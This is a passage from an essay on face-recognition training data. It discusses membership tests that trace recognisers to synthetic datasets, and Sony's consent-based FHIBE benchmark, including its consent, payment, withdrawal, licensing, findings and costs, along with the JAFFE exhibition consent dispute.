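The test identified the right synthetic dataset for all 11 recognisers, usually by a wide margin. It was much less successful at identifying the real photographs behind the synthetic faces. The researchers took the lowest-scoring of seven real datasets as the answer, and the generator had used that dataset in six of the 11 cases (54.5%). A random pick from the seven would be right about 16% of the time, so the recognisers do seem to carry some trace of the original photographs. But FFHQ was among the sources of seven of the 11 synthetic datasets, so answering "FFHQ"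 every time would have been right more often than the test was.

One of the errors is debatable. The test pointed to CASIA-WebFace for Digi2Real. Its makers used WebFace42M instead, but the two datasets probably overlap. With only 11 recognisers, a single case changes the result by nine percentage points.

The conditions were also favourable, because every recogniser had the same architecture and learned from a single dataset, whereas a company may combine several. The tester needs a copy of the right dataset among the candidates. The tester also needs the embeddings, but a border gate or a phone normally shows only whether it has accepted a face. Within these limits, the result for synthetic datasets is still useful, because an auditor could check a developer's statement about its training data without seeing the data itself.

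### A traced dataset and an exposed person

Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that this test and the search for close pairs could together trace a recogniser in use back to the real people behind its training data. But the two steps establish different things, and the connection between them is weak.

If the membership test links a company's recogniser to DCFace, and DCFace's makers have published which real photographs they used, an actress in CASIA-WebFace has good reason to think that the product depends on a collection that includes her. The test doesn't reveal what she looks like, and none of the synthetic faces has to resemble her. It also doesn't show that her own pictures made any difference, or that the developers kept them when they cleaned the data. Such evidence might help plaintiffs who have to prove that a company used their photographs, but it would support a claim about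 the dataset better than one about a particular person.

Suppose a woman finds a face that looks like hers in a synthetic dataset. Anyone who knows her might recognise her, and she may object to the picture wherever it came from. But the likeness does not prove that the generator learned from her photographs, because it could have learned from photographs of another woman who looks like her, or produced the face by chance. A near-copy of one particular photograph of her, with the same pose, background and lighting, would be much better evidence that it had learned from her photographs.

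*This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (2021) describes an attack that comes closer to connecting a person with a generator. The generator was trained on part of VGGFace2, and some of the faces it produced were clearly new pictures of people in the training data. The attacker trains a classifier on different photographs of people who might have been in that data, then runs it on many generated faces. If the faces resemble certain people unusually often, those people were probably in the training set. The attacker does not need the original photographs, but does need other pictures of the same people, which are easier to find for public figures than for private individuals.

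None of these tests can establish that a person's photographs were not used. A generator can learn from the person's pictures without producing a recognisable likeness, and a recogniser trained on the generated faces may show no sign of their source. Many new datasets also rely on generators such as Stable Diffusion, whose training data is too large to search exhaustively or, for some models, not public.

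## Face datasets collected with consent

Dataset makers who ask people for their photographs and keep the signed forms have a record of whose faces they used. FERET's makers did this in the 1990s, and the 511 people whose head scans were used to create DigiFace-1M also consented. The most thoroughly documented recent dataset of this kind is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in November 2025 to test whether computer vision systems work equally well for different people. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 paid participants from 81 countries and territories.

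### What Sony told the participants

Sony hired data vendors to collect photographs from crowdworkers around the world. Participants sent in up to ten photographs of themselves, according to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025). They could use old pictures if the camera was recent enough, so the dataset spans 2011 to 2024. They also stated their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, which annotators of scraped pictures have to guess.

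According to Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, the vendors had to tell people in the invitation that the project aimed to make AI systems fairer, that their pictures would be public but their names would not, and roughly what the work paid. The vendors also had to warn them that somebody might misuse the pictures, for example to make deepfakes or to pose as the participant online. Participants then signed a form agreeing to the sharing of their biometric data and its transfer to the United States.

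Sony did not let vendors reward participants for recruiting others or help participants through the forms, because it did not want anyone to feel rushed. Since all the documents were in English, participants had to answer at least two of three multiple-choice language questions correctly. This check was weak, because if every question had three options, like the published example, someone guessing at random would pass 26% of the time, or 45% with the second attempt Sony allowed.

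Sony accepted only adults. Alice Xiang, who led the project, says in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that pictures of children would have made the dataset more useful but raised difficult questions about privacy and rights. Sony also excluded residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and California, among other places. The datasheet does not explain why, but the risk of lawsuits is a likely reason, since Illinois and Texas have biometric laws that give people some of the strongest legal rights to be asked for consent.

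### Pay, bystanders and impostors

Sony required vendors to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that. Vendors offered more to people who were hard to recruit, such as older people.

A second person could appear in a photograph only after signing the same kind of form. Sony painted over anyone else, along with number plates and identity documents, and staff checked the results by eye. About one image in ten needed such changes. Sony used a version of Stable Diffusion, a model trained on pictures that included other strangers. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), the team considered blurring bystanders instead, but a person whose face is blurred can still be recognised by a tattoo or birthmark.

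People who submitted photographs also had to confirm that they had the right to license them. FHIBE's makers therefore sought both the photographer's permission and the consent of the person pictured, two things that makers of Flickr datasets had tended to confuse.

Sony rejected about a fifth of the images that vendors delivered (5,855 of 28,703) because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 images of 1,718 people because it suspected that someone else had submitted them. Some appeared in web searches, and others showed a landmark that did not match the stated location.

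Sony then examined a random sample of 400 of the 2,017 people who remained, found pictures of 14 of them online, and removed them too. At the same rate, around 55 of the people it did not check as closely would also have pictures online. This does not prove fraud, since participants may have posted the pictures themselves, but FHIBE could still contain a few people whose pictures were submitted without their knowledge.

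Sony could have reduced this risk by checking identity documents, but it chose not to ask for anything as intrusive as a driving licence, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025). Generous pay probably made it worse. Xiang and colleagues suggest that some people submitted pictures of others, or claimed to live in richer countries, to earn more. A photo session like FERET's avoids most of these problems because the person who signs the form is the person being photographed.

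### How withdrawal works

Participants in Sony's dataset can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep their payment. They write to Sony, which verifies their identity and aims to act within 30 days. Sony then releases a new version without the withdrawn data and emails everyone who has downloaded the dataset, telling them to delete the old version. Where possible, it replaces a withdrawn picture with one of someone similar in age, pronouns and ancestry. Sony will not keep anyone's data for more than 20 years.

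Withdrawal from FHIBE works better than withdrawal from a dataset like DukeMTMC because Sony knows who has a copy. Users had to register and agree to delete old versions, though Sony cannot see whether they do.

In October 2026 Sony used its power to recall the dataset for a different reason, which was to move FHIBE to Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform. Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026) ended all earlier licences and required everyone who had downloaded the dataset from the old site to delete their copies. They can download it again from the new platform. Microsoft and Duke did not ask users to delete their copies when they withdrew their datasets in 2019.

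### What users may do with the pictures

When FHIBE was released, its terms allowed companies as well as universities to use it, but only to measure and reduce bias. Users could not try to identify anyone in it, pass on the images, or use it to evaluate systems for law enforcement or emotion recognition. They also could not train models on it, except for tools that detect or reduce bias.

The training ban keeps the pictures usable as a benchmark and protects the participants. FHIBE lists their pronouns and ancestry, and Xiang told AIhub that the team did not want anyone to use these labels to train race or gender classifiers. Xiang and colleagues add that an image generator trained on the pictures might reproduce a participant's likeness.

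### What the tests found

Sony tested existing models on eight tasks, including face detection and face verification. Older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry appeared more often among the groups with the worst results, although the pattern varied between models. Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, so Sony compared only groups with at least ten people.

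The detailed labels were most useful for finding causes. Three face recognisers, including ArcFace, were less accurate for people who use "she". Xiang and colleagues traced this to hairstyles, which varied more within that group. A developer could therefore make the recogniser less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces. One face detector was less accurate for people who use "he", partly because it performed poorly on bald heads.

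Programs that detect people in pictures did better on darker skin in FHIBE but on lighter skin in FACET, a benchmark collected without consent. Much of the difference seemed to depend on how much of the body was visible. When Sony looked only at FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body, the gap between skin tones was no longer statistically significant. A benchmark collected with consent can thus mislead in the same way as a scraped one if users read only the overall scores.

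Sony also tested two general models, CLIP from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023. CLIP associated people of African and Asian ancestry with rural scenes. When asked about a person's occupation, BLIP-2 sometimes gave answers such as "drug dealer", and did so more often for some groups than others. Developers of newer models, which may behave differently, can run the same tests.

The recognisers in these tests were all trained on VGGFace2 or a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. The people pictured in those datasets had not consented to the use of their images, unlike the people in FHIBE, who agreed to help reveal the models' faults.

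### What half a million consented photographs would cost

Sony paid about $308,500 for the images it collected, plus about $450,000 for quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total of $758,500 comes to $73.51 for each of the 10,318 images released. At that price, a dataset the size of CASIA-WebFace (494,414 images) would cost about $36 million.

That figure assumes that every expense grows in step with the number of images, which is too pessimistic, because a team needs to build its platform and write its consent form only once. The result changes considerably with other assumptions:

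| Assumption | Cost of 494,414 images |
|---|---|
| All costs grow with the number of images released | $36.3 million |
| Only the payments to vendors grow, with as many images rejected as for FHIBE | $15.2 million |
| Only the payments to vendors grow, with no images rejected | $5.8 million |

The last row is unrealistic, since some people will always send blurred pictures or incomplete forms. The middle row is probably too low for a dataset made the same way, because Sony counts quality checks as a fixed cost even though more images need more checking. The figures exclude the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on FHIBE, at least part-time, over two to three years.

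A training set could also be simpler than FHIBE. Training a face recogniser requires labels showing which pictures are of the same person, but not labels for the weather or outlines of the person's clothes. A photo session would be cheaper still. Each participant in the Chicago Face Database, a collection of portraits for psychologists, received $20. Paying that to as many people as CASIA-WebFace contains would cost $211,500, excluding staff and studios. The pictures would vary much less, though, because each person would be photographed on one day in one room.

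Few university laboratories could spend $15 million on photographs, but a large company could. Facebook paid $650 million to settle the Illinois case over its tag suggestions. The largest datasets would cost much more than $15 million. On the assumptions in the middle row, 5.8 million images, the size of MS1MV2, would cost about $174 million.

### Why a benchmark does not replace a training set

Even without the ban on training, FHIBE would be far too small to replace CASIA-WebFace. It has 15,474 pairs of faces that show the same person, while CASIA-WebFace, with about 47 pictures per person, has more than 11 million. Sony limited each participant to ten pictures, so collecting as many pictures as CASIA-WebFace has would take nearly 50,000 people, and there would still be fewer views of each person to train on.

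Consented pictures also tend to be easier. FHIBE's participants usually stand near the camera and in the middle of the frame, and on many tasks models scored higher on FHIBE than on scraped benchmarks. Xiang and colleagues compared datasets by their Vendi score, which is higher the more the images differ from one another:

| Dataset | Consent | People | Images or videos | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
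| Casual Conversations, version 1 | Yes | 3,011 | 45,186 videos | 28.65 |
| Casual Conversations, version 2 | Yes | 5,567 | 26,467 videos | 41.92 |
| FHIBE | Yes | 1,981 | 10,318 images | 69.61 |
| MIAP | No | Not labelled by person | 13,762 images | 151.22 |

A small consented collection could be useful for training alongside synthetic faces. George and Marcel improved on Digi2Real's results by adding scraped pictures of up to 2,000 people, almost exactly the number Sony recruited. A team could recruit that many people and ask for consent to training from the start. Xiang hopes for a similar compromise, in which developers learn to train on less data while others find ways to collect more data ethically.

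Companies that sell data may be able to collect on a larger scale. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Unidata expands demographic diversity in biometric liveness dataset* that the company Unidata has expanded a collection to 53,870 videos, including attacks with silicone masks. Developers use such data to train systems for liveness detection, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera and not a mask or a photograph. This is a different task from telling people apart. Someone who puts on a silicone mask for a recording presumably knows about the recording, but may not know how it will be used or be able to withdraw, so a buyer should ask to see the consent form.

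### Casual Conversations and the cost of a strict licence

Meta's two Casual Conversations datasets are the closest comparison to FHIBE. In both versions, participants talk on video and state their own age and gender, while annotators label their skin tone. The first version was recorded in five American cities and the second in seven countries. Most people face the camera indoors with only their head and shoulders visible, so the videos are of little use for testing software that finds people at a distance. Xiang and colleagues, who made the rival FHIBE dataset, note that the second version is described as consent-based but without further details of how Meta obtained the consent. Meta could answer this criticism by publishing its consent form.

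Dooley and colleagues left the first version of Casual Conversations out of their 2022 study because its licence might have forbidden adding noise to the images. This left them without its self-reported ages, and the three remaining datasets had no usable labels for skin type or lighting. They could still look for bias by age and gender presentation. However, an earlier study of commercial face detectors that included Casual Conversations had also found more failures for people with darker skin and people in dim light, and they could not check whether academic detectors had the same faults.

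FHIBE could cause the same difficulty. According to Hutiri and Hoag, users may add their own labels but may not create derivative works of the images, and a cautious lawyer might count a noisy copy as a derivative work. Sony is unlikely to have intended to forbid such copies, since Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* lists image restoration among the intended tests, and researchers normally test restoration by first damaging a good image.

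### The JAFFE photographs at an art exhibition

In 1996, the psychologist and computer scientist Michael Lyons and two colleagues made JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions. The women agreed to the use of their pictures in non-commercial scientific research and to limited reproduction in scholarly articles. The dataset is an example of how easily people, including those who object to scraping, can overlook the scope of consent.

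In September 2019 Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen opened "Training Humans", an exhibition in Milan about the pictures used to develop computer vision, which included pictures from JAFFE and FERET. Crawford had criticised the use of private pictures without consent, and the essay accompanying the exhibition objected to the collection of pictures from unsuspecting Flickr users. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, accuses Crawford and Paglen of a double standard because they had not asked the women in JAFFE for consent to show their pictures.

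The Fondazione Prada replied that the exhibition it hosted counted as non-commercial scientific research. Lyons points out that visitors bought tickets and that the museum sold a catalogue containing the faces. A second exhibition was held at Maxim's, a Paris restaurant, during a fashion event. Even if the exhibitions were research, they were not scholarly articles.

Crawford said that visitors who recognised themselves could have their picture removed. Like other opt-outs, this helps only people who find out that their picture is being used. It also came too late, because visitors and press photographers had already taken pictures of the walls, which spread through social media and news sites. One woman in JAFFE, by then well known in her profession, was shocked to learn that Getty Images was selling a photograph that clearly showed her face. Lyons got it taken down after several days of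 emails and phone calls, but he could not remove the other copies.

Lyons's objection about consent is valid, although he is a party to the dispute. Crawford and Paglen had a serious purpose, since the public can judge these datasets better after seeing them, but they could have pursued it by asking Lyons to contact the women or by covering the faces of those who had not agreed.

Lyons made the JAFFE pictures to study how people perceive expressions. He later worked with a computer vision researcher who used them to train software, and many others have since used them to compare algorithms. These uses fit the wording of the women's consent because they were still scientific research, but it is less certain that volunteers for a psychology experiment in 1996 had them in mind.

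Xiang and colleagues make a similar point about Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. Its makers explain how they obtained consent, but they did not list AI development as a purpose, and nothing indicates that people agreed to have their biometric data processed.

### Payment as pressure

About 71.5% of FHIBE's images come from lower-middle-income countries, and 44.7% come from Africa. This fills a gap left by scraped datasets, which contain few people from these places. It also means that a wealthy company bought photographs mainly from people in poorer countries. The offer of 12 times the minimum wage was difficult to refuse, and some people may have needed the money too much to think hard about the risk of deepfakes.

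The sums were smaller than that multiple suggests. Sony paid vendors an average of $10.75 per image and took at most ten images from each person, so the average participant cannot have received more than about $108, even if the vendors kept nothing. That may still be a lot of money in some of the participants' countries, but paying them less would not have made them freer to refuse. Recruiting only in rich countries would again have left out people in poorer ones.

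Sony's most useful protection is that participants keep their payment if they withdraw, so someone who agreed when they were short of money can later change their mind without having to repay it. To withdraw, they have to remember the project, which is easier for them than for people in a scraped dataset because they received a copy of the consent form.

### Uses nobody could foresee

A consent form cannot list tests that nobody has invented yet. Near the end of the project, Sony's team added tests of CLIP and BLIP-2 that were not in the original plan. In one test, they showed BLIP-2 every photograph and asked about the person's criminal convictions, to see which groups received the most offensive answers. The test found bias, which participants had agreed to help find, but few of them can have expected a program to speculate about their criminal history.

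Asking participants for consent to a purpose, and ruling out the uses they are most likely to object to, is a reasonable substitute for asking them again before each new test, which would soon become tiresome for participants and researchers. This works only if the dataset's makers keep to the purpose. If Sony ever wanted to allow training on FHIBE, it should ask the participants again, using the email addresses it already has.

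### What withdrawal cannot undo

A Sony lawyer describes the message to participants as "this isn't forever. You can take your data back." But the consent form states that withdrawal does not affect publications, software or other technology that third parties have already derived from the data. Deleting Sony's copy also does not delete any copy that somebody has kept against the rules.

The ban on training limits the damage, but a training set collected with consent could not have this safeguard. Its makers could promise to leave a withdrawn participant's photographs out of the next model they train, and tell participants before they sign that the existing model will stay in use.
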